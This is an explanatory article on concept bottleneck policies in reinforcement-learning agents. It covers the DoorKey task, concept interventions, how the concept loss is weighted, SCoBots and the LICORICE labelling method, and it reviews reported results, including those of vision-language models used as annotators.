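# Concept-based representations in reinforcement-learning agents and the control they give over behaviour

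## Reinforcement-learning agents and human-readable concepts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that increase the numerical reward it receives from its surroundings. Most agents now compute their actions with a neural network, and the numbers inside the network are unlabelled. Someone who watches the agent turn left cannot tell from those numbers whether a wall, a goal or some accident of training caused the turn.

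In a concept-based representation, some of the values inside an agent's network stand for concepts a person can name, such as "the door is open" or "the ball is above the paddle". If the agent uses those values to choose its actions, a person can read them, and can also overwrite one and watch what the agent does next. Because an agent acts many times in a row, a changed value may alter a single move or everything that follows, and the result may not be what the person intended.

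### The DoorKey task

DoorKey is a simple example task from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds for testing agents. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (2026) describes a layout in which a wall with one locked door separates a key in the left room from a goal in the right. The agent has to fetch the key, open the door and walk to the goal. Farama's *Door Key*, the official documentation page, lists seven actions, two of which have no use here. The other five are turning left, turning right, moving forward, picking up an object, and toggling the object in front, which is how the agent opens the door.

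The *state*, $s$, is the whole situation at one moment, including the agent's position and direction, the key's location, and whether the door is locked, closed or open. The agent's *observation* may contain only part of the state. In the standard version, the agent sees a patch of 7 × 7 tiles, so it doesn't see most of a 16 × 16 grid. Papers often write $s$ for both the state and the observation.

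A *policy*, $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent picks an *action*, $a$, in each state. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after an action. DoorKey gives a reward of 0 until the agent reaches the goal, and then gives 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed). An agent that uses half the allowed steps receives 0.55, one that arrives on the last allowed step receives 0.1, and one that runs out of time receives 0. The *return* is the total reward over an episode (one run from start to finish), often with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay.

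The last definition is the *action value*, which Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, write in the usual way:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big]$$

The action value is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows its policy afterwards. Suppose the agent stands before the locked door with the key in hand and has 200 steps in all. Toggling opens the door. Turning left wastes two steps, because the agent has to turn back, so its action value is lower than that of toggling by 0.9 × 2/200, or 0.009, assuming good play afterwards and no discounting. Mistakes in DoorKey tend to reduce the return only slightly, provided the agent stops making them.

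### Concepts about the present and about the future

A *concept* is a human-readable property with a definite value in each state, so it is a function of the state. Raman and colleagues use yes-or-no concepts, $c_i: S \to \{0,1\}$, but concepts can take more than two values. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) describe DoorKey with twelve concepts in *LICORICE*, a method for training concept-based agents with few labels. Seven give the column and row of the agent, the key and the door, and the direction the agent faces. One records whether the door is open, and four record whether the agent could move right, down, left or up. Rewritten as yes-or-no questions, the twelve become 46. The agent, key and door start in different places from episode to episode, so an agent cannot memorise where the door is, and the concepts have to make sense in every arrangement.

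The value of each of these concepts can be determined by looking at the whole board. Other concepts describe what the agent is going to do. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. One of their concepts assigns each square the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, or NEVER if the agent will not step there again. The DoorKey equivalent would be "I will step on this square from the left".

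A concept about the future is, strictly, a function of the state and the policy together, so its value can't be read from the board alone. Bush and colleagues could label a square only after watching the agent play out the episode. Two agents in the same state can have different futures if, for example, one of them tends to stay close to the wall.

### Two origins in image classification

The idea of making a modern neural network decide through named concepts comes largely from work on images. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks to grade arthritis in knee x-rays and to identify bird species. One part of each network, $g$, turned the image $x$ into a list of concept values. The concepts were ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs, for the x-rays and 112 attributes, such as wing colour, for the birds. A second part, $f$, computed the answer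 from that list alone, so the prediction was $f(g(x))$.

Earlier systems of this kind had been less accurate than networks that go straight from pixels to answer, but these were roughly as accurate. On the x-rays, the better versions had a slightly lower error than an ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441, on a severity scale from 0 to 3), but on the birds, the best version misclassified 19.9% of photographs against the ordinary network's 17.5%. The advantage is that a person can correct the model's concepts. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image can overwrite that value and let $f$ compute the grade again. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten x-ray concepts with their true values, the error dropped from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

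For an agent, the observation takes the place of the picture and the action takes the place of the diagnosis:

$$a = f(g(s))$$

Here $g$ is the *concept predictor* and $f$ the *action selector*, and a policy of this form is a *concept bottleneck policy*. Ye and colleagues point out that the same structure works for agents that choose by comparing action values, with $f$ producing $Q(s,a)$. In their DoorKey agent, $g$ takes an image and outputs the twelve values, which are the only input to $f$.

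An *intervention* overwrites some of the predicted concept values and runs $f$ again. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the edited list as $\tilde{c} = \{\hat{c}_{\setminus \mathcal{S}}, c_{\mathcal{S}}\}$, where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of concepts the person corrects and the hat marks a prediction. The new output is $f(\tilde{c})$. This works as intended only if $f$ has no other source of information. Koh and colleagues warned that a direct path from input to output undermines the edit, since that path may carry information about the same concept. A similar problem arises when a concept's value encodes information beyond the named concept.

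Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, worked instead with image classifiers that had already been trained, but not on the concepts in question. To represent the concept "striped", for example, the analyst collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations (the internal numbers) at one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. The vector at right angles to its dividing boundary is the *concept activation vector*, $v$, a direction in activation space that stands for "striped".

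To test whether stripes matter to the answer "zebra", the analyst checks whether a tiny step along $v$ would raise the network's zebra score $h$. It would if the directional derivative $\nabla h(z) \cdot v$ is positive, where $z$ is the activations. The concept's overall score is the share of zebra pictures for which this derivative is positive. Because any random set of pictures also yields a vector, Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and discarded vectors whose scores did not differ reliably from 0.5.

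These two papers illustrate two approaches to a concept-based agent. A designer can build the concepts in during training, as Ye and colleagues did for DoorKey, but this requires labels. An analyst can instead look for concepts in an existing agent, as Bush and colleagues did for Sokoban, but the network may not represent the concept at all. Koh and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small scale, using birds. Simple classifiers reading an ordinary network's activations got about 9% of the attributes wrong, against about 3% for the bottleneck. The approaches can also be combined, as in some of the methods that *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reviews, which use a small labelled dataset to turn a layer of an already trained network into a bottleneck.

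However the concept was produced, editing it changes a number inside the network, not the world. Koh and colleagues stress this for x-rays, and it also applies to agents. If someone sets "door open" to 1 while the door is locked, the door stays locked and the agent acts on a falsehood. If someone sets "I will step on this square from the left" to true, the value may be false at first and become true ten steps later because the agent acted on it. Editing a concept about the present therefore corrects the agent if the new value is right and deceives it if the value is wrong, while editing a concept about the future is closer to giving an order.

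### Why a sequence of decisions is harder

Shin and colleagues found that a single wrongly predicted concept raised the error in bird identification by 25%. A bird classifier's answer does not affect which photograph it receives next, but in DoorKey the agent's action determines what it sees next, so a mistake can carry over into later steps.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analysed how errors can accumulate when an agent learns by copying an expert. Suppose the agent errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step in the situations the expert encounters, and the task lasts $T$ steps. If each error had no effect on later steps, the agent would make $T\epsilon$ errors on average. But a single error can lead the agent into a situation the expert never demonstrated, where it may err again, and the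 expected number of extra errors can then reach $T^2\epsilon$. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, this raises the expected number of errors from one to as many as 100.

The extra cost grows more slowly when mistakes can be repaired quickly. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the episode if the expert took over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches. If the expert could get back on course within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant. If not, $u$ can be as large as the episode length, and the quadratic growth returns. For continuous actions, such as the forces a robot applies, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that in some problems errors grow exponentially with the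 length of the task.

These theorems concern imitation, not concepts, so they are a weak basis for estimating numbers for edited agents. Still, a wrong or edited concept affects an episode as any other error does, by changing an action and therefore what follows. Suppose the DoorKey agent is at the locked door again, key in hand, and someone sets "door open" to 1 for one step. The agent walks forward, bumps into the door, and toggles it on the next step, when the true value is restored. The edit has wasted one step out of 200. If the value is instead held at 1 for the whole episode, the agent may keep walking into the door until time runs out, for a return of 0, although the edit and the first action were the same in both cases. A single error can do more damage in Sokoban, where a badly pushed box can make the puzzle unsolvable.

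The same delay makes it harder to know which concepts are useful. In a DoorKey-like example from Raman and colleagues, the location of the door is useful only if the agent can first obtain the key. In classification, one can check a concept against the label immediately, whereas in reinforcement learning its usefulness may become clear only many actions later.

### Four claims about a concept

Researchers report quite different findings as evidence that a concept matters to an agent, and it is easy to take support for a modest claim as support for an ambitious one. There are at least four, in rough order of strength:

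1. An observer can read the concept from the agent.
2. The agent's action depends on the concept.
3. Editing the concept produces the intended action.
4. Editing the concept produces the intended course of the episode.

For an agent trained without concepts, the usual test of readability is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict the concept from the network's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) points out that the probe and the network are trained separately, so a successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it. An agent's activations could encode the colour of the key, for example, without the colour ever affecting what the agent does. The probe may also have learned to work out the concept itself. To check for this, Bush and colleagues trained comparison probes on the raw Sokoban board, and the probes on the agent's activations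 did far better.

Showing that an agent's behaviour depends on a concept requires an experiment on the network. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced one for language models, which removes a property from the representation and tests whether behaviour changes. It found that high probe accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model relied on the property. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still urge researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from the mere presence of information. In a concept bottleneck policy, the action depends on the concept layer by construction, though $f$ may ignore any single concept in it. *Prism* (2026) measured how much the move depends on the concept in an agent that plays the board game Go. It replaced the agent's concept with each of five others in 500 positions, and the chosen move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500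 trials. This is good evidence that the concept influences the move, but it does not show that the new moves were ones anyone wanted.

That requires the person making the edit to name the desired action beforehand. Ye and colleagues show two DoorKey situations in which changing only the door-open concept corrects the agent's next action. They present these as illustrations and do not report a success rate over many situations.

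Demonstrating control over an episode also requires specifying an outcome and checking that the agent reached it. Bush and colleagues built Sokoban levels with a short route and a long one, then added concept vectors to the agent's activations to make it solve the puzzle by the long route. At the most responsive layer, this worked in 98.8% of attempts to redirect the agent's own path. They kept part of the intervention in place at every step, so the result is evidence for the effect of a sustained intervention more than of a single one.

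*Escaping Local Views* (2026) studied agents fighting as a team in a simulated battle. Fixing one concept at 0 or 1 cut the win rate from 1.00 to between 0.00 and 0.70, depending on the concept and the value, with ten episodes per setting. The concepts clearly affected the outcome, but a large effect alone doesn't show control over behaviour, and the study didn't specify a particular course of battle that each edit should produce.

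The last two claims in the list also don't imply each other. An agent redirected to a longer route may take the same first few steps as before and leave its old path only at the fork, so the episode can go as intended even though the agent's next action didn't change. And an agent that toggles the door exactly when someone wants it to can still fail to reach the goal.

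## Training a policy to decide through named concepts

In a concept bottleneck policy, the concept predictor $g$ learns from labels and the action selector $f$ learns from reward. The usual way to train both at once is to add two losses (numbers that training tries to make small):

$$L = L_{RL} + \lambda L_C$$

The first term, $L_{RL}$, is the loss of whichever reinforcement-learning algorithm the designer uses. The second, the *concept loss*, grows as the predicted concepts differ more from their labels. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much a wrong concept matters compared with a shortfall in reward.

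### The concept loss and its weight

*Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2022) applies concept bottleneck policies to teams of agents, and *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) gives the details. The concept loss is a sum with one term per concept, and the form of each term depends on the kind of concept. A scalar concept, such as a position, uses the squared error $(c - \hat{c})^2$. A yes-or-no concept uses the log loss $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. The same formula works for a categorical concept, which has several options, if the network's probabilities for all the options add up to 1.

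Suppose a DoorKey agent predicts that the key is in column 3.5 when it is in column 4, gives "door open" a probability of 0.9 when the door is open, and gives a probability of 0.7 to the direction it is facing. The three loss terms are 0.25, 0.11 and 0.36, which sum to about 0.71. With $\lambda = 0.1$, they add 0.07 to the total loss.

The choice of formula determines which errors count as small. When the answer is column 4, squared error sensibly penalises a guess of column 3 less than a guess of column 1. But if the four directions were numbered 0 to 3, squared error would treat 0 and 3 as far apart, although they differ by only a quarter turn. A network can also get a low loss by never predicting rare options. Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore used the focal loss for their discrete concepts.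 It multiplies the log loss by a power of $(1 - p)$, so examples that the network already gets right add very little to the total.

Grupen took the concept labels from the game simulator and kept the concept loss out of the reward. An agent rewarded for predicting concepts accurately could earn that reward by staying where they are easy to predict.

One of Grupen's test games is Clean Up, in which agents earn reward by harvesting apples, but the apples grow only if some agents leave to clean a river. Each agent receives its own position and orientation and an image of the 5 × 5 cells around it. From these it must predict the position and orientation of the agents, including teammates who may be outside the image, and the positions of the nearest pollution and apple. The agents learn through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes an action more likely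 if it turned out better than expected and limits how far a single update can change the policy.

Grupen trained ten policies at each of nine values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 10. For $\lambda$ up to 0.5, the concept agents earned as much reward as ordinary PPO agents in every environment, including Clean Up and several versions of a cooking game. The reward fell when $\lambda$ was above 0.75. It dropped to zero at 5 and above in every environment except the simplest kitchen, where each of the two cooks has a full set of ingredients and tools.

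The collapse happens because each training step follows the gradient $\nabla L_{RL} + \lambda \nabla L_C$, the direction in which the total loss changes fastest. When $\lambda$ is large, the second term determines that direction almost alone, so the network keeps improving its description of the kitchen but stops learning to cook. The balance between the two terms depends on the size of the rewards and the units of the concepts, so 0.5 is not a general threshold. For example, a position in pixels produces much larger squared errors than the same position in grid cells. Grupen advises training an agent without the concept loss first, to see what reward is possible, and then looking for a $\lambda$ that gives accurate concepts with little loss of reward.

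Grupen's ordinary PPO agent had the same architecture as the concept agent, including the narrow layer, and differed only in having no concept loss ($\lambda = 0$). The result therefore shows that attaching names to the numbers in that layer did not reduce performance. Finding out whether the narrow layer itself reduced performance would require a comparison with an unrestricted network.

The two parts can be trained jointly or sequentially. In *joint* training, the reward gradient passes through $f$ into $g$, so optimising for reward can change the concept values. In *sequential* training, $g$ learns only from the labels, and $f$ learns to act on $g$'s predictions. Grupen approximated sequential training by blocking the gradient between $f$ and $g$, and in the simplest kitchen both versions ended with similar rewards.

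### A residual channel for what the concepts leave out

A strict bottleneck assumes that the concepts contain everything the agent needs. Zabounidis and colleagues relaxed this by adding a residual channel, a list $r$ of $k$ unnamed numbers that the action selector receives alongside the predicted concepts:

$$a = f(\hat{c}, r), \qquad r \in \mathbb{R}^k$$

The agent has a strict bottleneck when $k = 0$ and approaches an ordinary network when $k$ is large. The method applies *whitening* to discourage the residual from duplicating the concepts. Whitening rescales and rotates the values in each training batch so that they are uncorrelated. The procedure is iterative, and Zabounidis and colleagues often stopped it early because full whitening made training unstable. Even complete whitening would remove only linear relationships, so the residual could still carry information about a concept in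 some other form.

They tested the design in a game of tag, in which defenders try to keep attackers from reaching a goal. Only the defenders learned, while the attackers followed scripts, moving at random or sweeping along the left or right side. The defenders had five kinds of concept: whether an opponent was within tagging range, which strategy the attackers were using, which opponent to pursue, and the relative orientation and position of each opponent. The agents with a residual had only the first three kinds. These are the win rates in simulation, with two training runs per entry in the main comparison.

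| Defending team | 2 v 2 | 3 v 3 | 5 v 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five kinds of concept, no residual | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Three kinds of concept, with residual | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Three kinds of concept, no residual | 0.23 | 0.27 | not reported |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.31 |

The second and third rows use the same named concepts, so comparing them is the fairest way to measure what the residual adds. The residual roughly doubled the win rate in the two smaller games, but not reliably. In the 2 v 2 game, the standard deviation between runs was 0.35, and some runs came close to the full-concept agent while others did much worse. In the 5 v 5 game, the residual agents failed to learn. Overall, agents did far better when the missing information was supplied as named concepts than when the network had to learn it through the residual.

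How much the residual reduces readability is harder to establish. In the 2 v 2 game, 23 of the 32 numbers that reached the action selector had no name. Zabounidis and colleagues conjecture that the action selector relies less on the concepts when the residual is larger, but they did not measure this. The agents' concept errors suggest that accuracy is not the main problem. The residual agents predicted the wrong target 24% of the time in the 2 v 2 game and 17% in the 3 v 3 game, against 20% and 23% for the agents without a residual. In the 5 v 5 game, where the residual agents failed to learn, the error was 52% with a residual and 13% without. An observer could therefore trust the displayed target about equally in both designs in the smaller games. But with a residual, the observer can no longer assume that the displayed concepts account for the action.

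### SCoBots: objects, relations and a decision tree

In both of these designs $f$ is a neural network, so a person can read what goes into a decision but not how the agent combines it. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to make that step readable too. Their agents, called SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents), play Atari video games. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) points out that most work on concept bottlenecks assumes a single layer of concepts. SCoBots have two, and the second layer consists of relations computed from the first:

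$$\text{frames} \;\rightarrow\; \text{objects} \;\rightarrow\; \text{relations} \;\rightarrow\; \text{action}$$

The first step turns recent frames of the game into a list of objects. Each object has properties such as its class ("ball", "flag"), its current and previous coordinates, its colour and its orientation.

The second step applies a fixed set of functions to the objects. Some take one object and compute a property such as its speed or velocity. Others take two objects and compute the straight-line distance between them, the signed distance along the horizontal or vertical axis, or the point where one object will cross the other's path. A person writes these functions, so nothing in this step is learned, and a user can add or remove them.

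The third step uses the relations to choose an action. Delfosse and colleagues first used PPO to train a small neural network for this, with two layers of 64 units. They then used VIPER, an algorithm that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, to convert the network into a decision tree, a series of tests that each compare one value with a threshold. VIPER has the current tree play the game, records the situations that arise and the action the network would choose in each, and fits a new tree to all the situations collected so far. It gives extra weight to situations in which a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. Collecting situations from the tree's own play guards against the accumulating errors that Ross and colleagues analysed.

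In Skiing, for example, the player steers a skier downhill between pairs of flags. If the skier is at horizontal position 60 and the left flag of the next pair is at 80, the relation function subtracts the first from the second and gets a signed distance of +20 pixels. The tree that Delfosse and colleagues show tests whether this distance exceeds 15. It does, so the agent turns right. Someone who thought the skier was turning too late would know to check the threshold of 15.

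Reading the trees also revealed a flaw in an unguided Pong agent, which positioned its paddle based mostly on the opponent's paddle rather than the ball.

The SCoBots in these experiments got their objects from OCAtari, a tool that reads object positions directly from the game's memory, instead of learning to recognise them from pixels. Delfosse and colleagues assumed that a good object detector was available. The first layer of concepts is therefore almost always correct, so the concept loss has no role in these agents.

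They compared the agents with PPO agents that learned from images, training each for 20 million frames with three random seeds. "Guided" SCoBots are those for which the researchers removed concepts they considered irrelevant and, in some games, added rewards. The average scores were:

| Game | SCoBots, unguided | SCoBots, guided | PPO from images | Random play | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 210 | 8,503 |
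| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 | 23.1 | 160.7 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 0 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 52 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 68 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −17,098 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −23.8 | −8.3 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots perform at least as well as the image-based agents on all nine games and slightly better on five, including Boxing. On Boxing, only the unguided SCoBots did better; the guided ones scored 69.0, compared with 90.3 for the image-based agents. The guided SCoBots did much better than the image-based agents on Skiing and Kangaroo, but this is weak evidence that concepts help, because the guided SCoBots received extra rewards that the image-based agents did not. Without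 guidance, SCoBots scored the same as the image-based agents on Skiing, and both did worse than random play.

The unguided agents make the cleaner comparison. They did better on Asterix, Boxing and Kangaroo, by more than the variation between runs. They did slightly worse on Freeway and about the same on the other games.

The researchers also tested the agents with less reliable object information, dropping 5% of detections and adding random errors to the coordinates with a standard deviation of 3 pixels on each axis. The agents still learned comparable policies on every game except Kangaroo. These were the neural versions, so the test does not show how the decision trees would perform with noisy inputs. A tree threshold such as 15 pixels could be sensitive to errors of that size.

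The second test removed the relations and left only the properties of individual objects. Without the relations, the neural versions performed clearly worse on one game, Seaquest, while the trees performed worse on six. A network can recover a distance by subtracting one coordinate from another, but a tree of this kind compares one value at a time with a constant. It therefore needs a separate branch for each range of skier positions to express "the flag is more than 15 pixels to the right of the skier". This makes the relations nearly essential if the final policy is to be a readable tree.

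### Whether readable concepts cost reward

Grupen and colleagues say their method provides interpretability without sacrificing performance, and the SCoBots scores are consistent with this. Adding a concept bottleneck to *Prism*'s Go-playing agents, described earlier, also caused no measurable loss in performance. These results are real, but the comparisons behind them are less demanding than the claim suggests.

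The SCoBots comparison is hard to interpret, mainly because the two kinds of agent had different inputs. SCoBots started with near-perfect object positions, while the image-based agents had to learn from pixels what an object was. That advantage could easily hide a loss caused by the bottleneck. The image-based agents were also weak in some games. In an older version of the Atari environments, which clipped rewards and did not randomly repeat actions, the researchers' own image-based PPO agents scored 13,297 on Kangaroo and 10,433 on Asterix. They report no SCoBots scores for that version.

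In *Prism*, one bottleneck agent appeared stronger than its unrestricted counterpart, but only because the unrestricted agent was still making occasional random moves during testing. The bottleneck agent also won all its games against the program GnuGo in the baseline condition, so those games cannot show whether it could have been stronger.

In the tag game, the strict bottleneck did well only with the full set of concepts. Even the full-concept agents lost their advantage when Zabounidis and colleagues moved them from simulation to real robots. Without corrections to their concepts, these agents won 25% of 20 games, while the ordinary network won 35%, mostly by driving in circles and constantly trying to tag. These are too few games to tell which was better, but they show that an advantage in simulation may depend on a concept predictor that works only there.

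Equal reward can also be misleading if the concept values carry extra information. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that a value which predicts a concept may also encode other things. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that concept-based image classifiers often fall significantly behind ordinary networks once researchers control for this leakage. They attribute the gap to concepts people chose in advance, which may not predict the answer well or may be impossible to learn from the data. An agent with hand-picked concepts could have the same problem.

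Recent work on harder tasks has mostly relaxed the requirement that a person define every concept. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that even "left of" means different things in different games. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder is useful only if the player is on the same platform, whereas in Seaquest the player can be left of a diver at any depth. Earlier agents of this type needed a person to define the concept separately for each game.

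GRAIL learns the definition instead. A small network takes the horizontal and vertical offset between two objects and outputs a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly "left of" applies. A language model writes a generic version of the concept as a short program, and a loss penalises differences between the network's and the program's outputs over a grid of possible offsets. This loss plays a similar role to $\lambda L_C$, but its weight can shrink during training so that the game's reward can adapt the concept. Without this loss, the agent could swap "left" and "right", since the reward does not determine which word goes with which function.

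Shindo and colleagues first trained the concepts in simplified versions of Kangaroo, Seaquest and Skiing, which had no enemies and gave rewards only for major goals. In these versions, GRAIL matched or outperformed agents with handwritten concepts. In the full games, they found a trade-off between maximising reward and completing the game's main goal. The full agent also blends its readable rules with a neural network that sees the pixels. In Kangaroo, for example, the blending rules favour the network when a monkey or a thrown coconut is nearby, so the agent is least readable when it is in the most danger. It also still relies on OCAtari to supply the objects.

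*Escaping Local Views* reports strong results on difficult battles in the strategy game StarCraft. On one of the hardest maps, its agents won more than 90% of battles, while QMIX, a standard method for training teams, levelled off at a much lower win rate. But besides the bottleneck, the agents also received a bonus for reaching situations whose next concepts they predicted poorly. When the researchers removed that bonus, performance on the same map fell sharply.

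Its concepts also have no labels. Each agent learns a set of concept slots, and the researchers work out afterwards what a slot responds to, such as a particular enemy unit. With only eight slots, performance dropped sharply on the hard map. Raising the number to 24 made little difference on small maps but helped considerably on complex ones, though it also gave people three times as many concepts to interpret.

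## Which concepts to use and how to label them

The concept loss needs labels. In a game, a program can read them from the simulator or the game's memory. Images from a car's camera come with no such record, so a person or another model has to label the concepts in each one. Someone first has to decide which concepts are worth labelling.

### The cost of labelling every state

When the concept predictor and the action selector train jointly, training requires a label for every state the agent visits. Ye and colleagues adapted the joint method of Zabounidis and colleagues for single agents and found that it used between 1 million and 15 million labels on each of five tasks. The DoorKey task took 4 million, each covering all twelve concepts in one picture. At ten seconds per picture, one person would need about 11,000 hours to label them, or more than five years of full-time work. A vision-language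 model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, would be faster, but millions of queries would be expensive and would slow training.

Labelling only a few hundred pictures saves effort, but the choice of pictures matters. At the start of training, an agent moves almost at random and seldom opens the door, so few pictures from that stage show it open. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so labelling a run of them wastes most of the effort. Labelling many other frames adds nothing because the concept predictor already classifies them correctly.

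### How LICORICE spends a small number of labels

LICORICE, which Ye and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, divides the labels equally among several rounds. In DoorKey there are 300 labels and two rounds, so each round has 150 labels to spend. A round has four steps:

1. The current agent plays, and the program keeps each frame with a probability of 0.1 until it has ten times as many frames as labels. In DoorKey this means keeping 1,500 frames from about 15,000 steps of play, so the kept frames are usually several steps apart.
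2. Five separate concept predictors, trained from scratch on the labels collected so far, predict the concepts in the kept frames. The annotator labels the 20 frames on which they disagree most. The five predictors then train again with the new labels, and this step repeats until the round's labels run out.
3. The agent's own concept predictor, $g$, trains on all the labels from this round and earlier ones.
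4. The program freezes $g$ and trains the action selector, $f$, on reward with PPO.

For a concept with a fixed set of options, the disagreement in step 2 is the share of the $N$ predictors that did not vote for the most popular answer:

$$\alpha(s) = 1 - \max_{c} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\tilde{g}_i(s) = c]$$

If three of the five predict that the door is open and two that it is closed, the disagreement is 0.4. If all five agree, it is 0. For a numerical concept, such as the angle of a pole, LICORICE uses the variance of the five predictions.

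As the agent improves, it reaches new situations, and alternating the last two steps lets the next round collect pictures of them for labelling. However, $f$ has to readjust whenever $g$ changes, and the DoorKey agent's reward dips at the start of the second round. In Boxing and Pong, which needed five rounds, $f$ could get stuck in behaviour learned early in training, so Ye and colleagues trained a new $f$ at the end, with a penalty for straying far from the previous policy. The penalty keeps the agent in situations similar to those in the labelled pictures.

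The table below compares LICORICE with the method that labels every state and with the best of three simpler methods that use the same small number of labels as LICORICE. The simpler methods label the first frames the agent sees, label frames at random moments, or choose frames by disagreement but only at the start of training. Rewards are percentages of what a PPO agent earned with the true concept values. In PixelCartPole the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in DynamicObstacles it crosses a small grid while avoiding two moving balls.

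| Task | Labels, LICORICE | Labels, every state | Reward, LICORICE | Reward, every state | Reward, best simpler method | Concept error, LICORICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 500 | 4 million | 100% | 100% | 36% | 0.02 (squared error) |
| DoorKey | 300 | 4 million | 99% | 100% | 89% | 5% |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 1 million | 99% | 97% | 99% | 0% |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 15 million | 100% | 100% | 96% | 5% |
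| Pong | 5,000 | 10 million | 100% | 100% | 98% | 24% |

LICORICE earned about the same reward as the unrestricted method with 2,000 to 13,000 times fewer labels. Its advantage over the simpler methods was large in PixelCartPole, moderate in DoorKey and small or absent elsewhere. The labels came from the games' source code or memory, which stood in for a perfect human annotator. People would make some mistakes, so they might need to label more pictures.

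The concepts were less reliable than the rewards suggest, so a high reward does not prove that an agent has learned its concepts. DoorKey has twelve concepts, and with an error of 5% per concept, about 46% of pictures would have at least one concept wrong if the errors were independent. The gap is wider in Pong, where an agent with only 1,000 labels earned 99% of the maximum reward while getting 65% of its concept values wrong. Many of those errors may be near misses, since a Pong concept has between 88 and 704 possible values and only an exact match counts.

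Ye and colleagues also removed each part of the method in turn. With a single round, the reward in PixelCartPole fell to 53%. Keeping consecutive frames made the labelled pictures in DoorKey much more alike, and the reward there fell to 78%. Ignoring disagreement reduced the reward to 82% in DoorKey and 58% in DynamicObstacles. The DynamicObstacles figure is hard to interpret because the results varied greatly between runs. The concept error there still rounded to zero, so something other than misread concepts must have gone wrong in the runs that failed.

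### Vision-language models as annotators

Ye and colleagues then replaced the perfect annotator with OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. The agents earned 83% of the maximum reward in DoorKey and 88% in DynamicObstacles, but only 22% in Boxing, 13% in Pong and 6% in PixelCartPole.

GPT-4o's errors largely explain the pattern. It mislabelled 13% of concept values in DynamicObstacles, 30% in DoorKey and more than 80% in Boxing and Pong, where it had to estimate positions exactly or to within a few pixels. In PixelCartPole it estimated the cart's position and the pole's angle well but not their speeds, because that requires comparing several frames. Even in DoorKey it misjudged whether the door was open in 38% of pictures, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

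More labels did not reliably improve performance. The DoorKey agent improved from 71% of the maximum reward with 100 labels to 83% with 300, but the Boxing agent fell from 34% with 1,000 labels to 22% with 3,000. Extra labels can average out random mistakes, but if an annotator keeps making the same mistake, the concept predictor learns it. In DoorKey, the trained agent's concept error was 31%, almost the same as GPT-4o's.

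These results are now dated, and other models tested since then differ widely. Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *See, Symbolize, Act*, asked three models to list the objects in frames from Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, with their coordinates. They scored the lists with F1, a measure that penalises both missed and invented objects and equals 1 for a perfect list. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.715, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.189 and GPT-4o 0.124. The frames included deliberately hard cases, such as a ball near a corner, so the scores may be lower than on ordinary frames.

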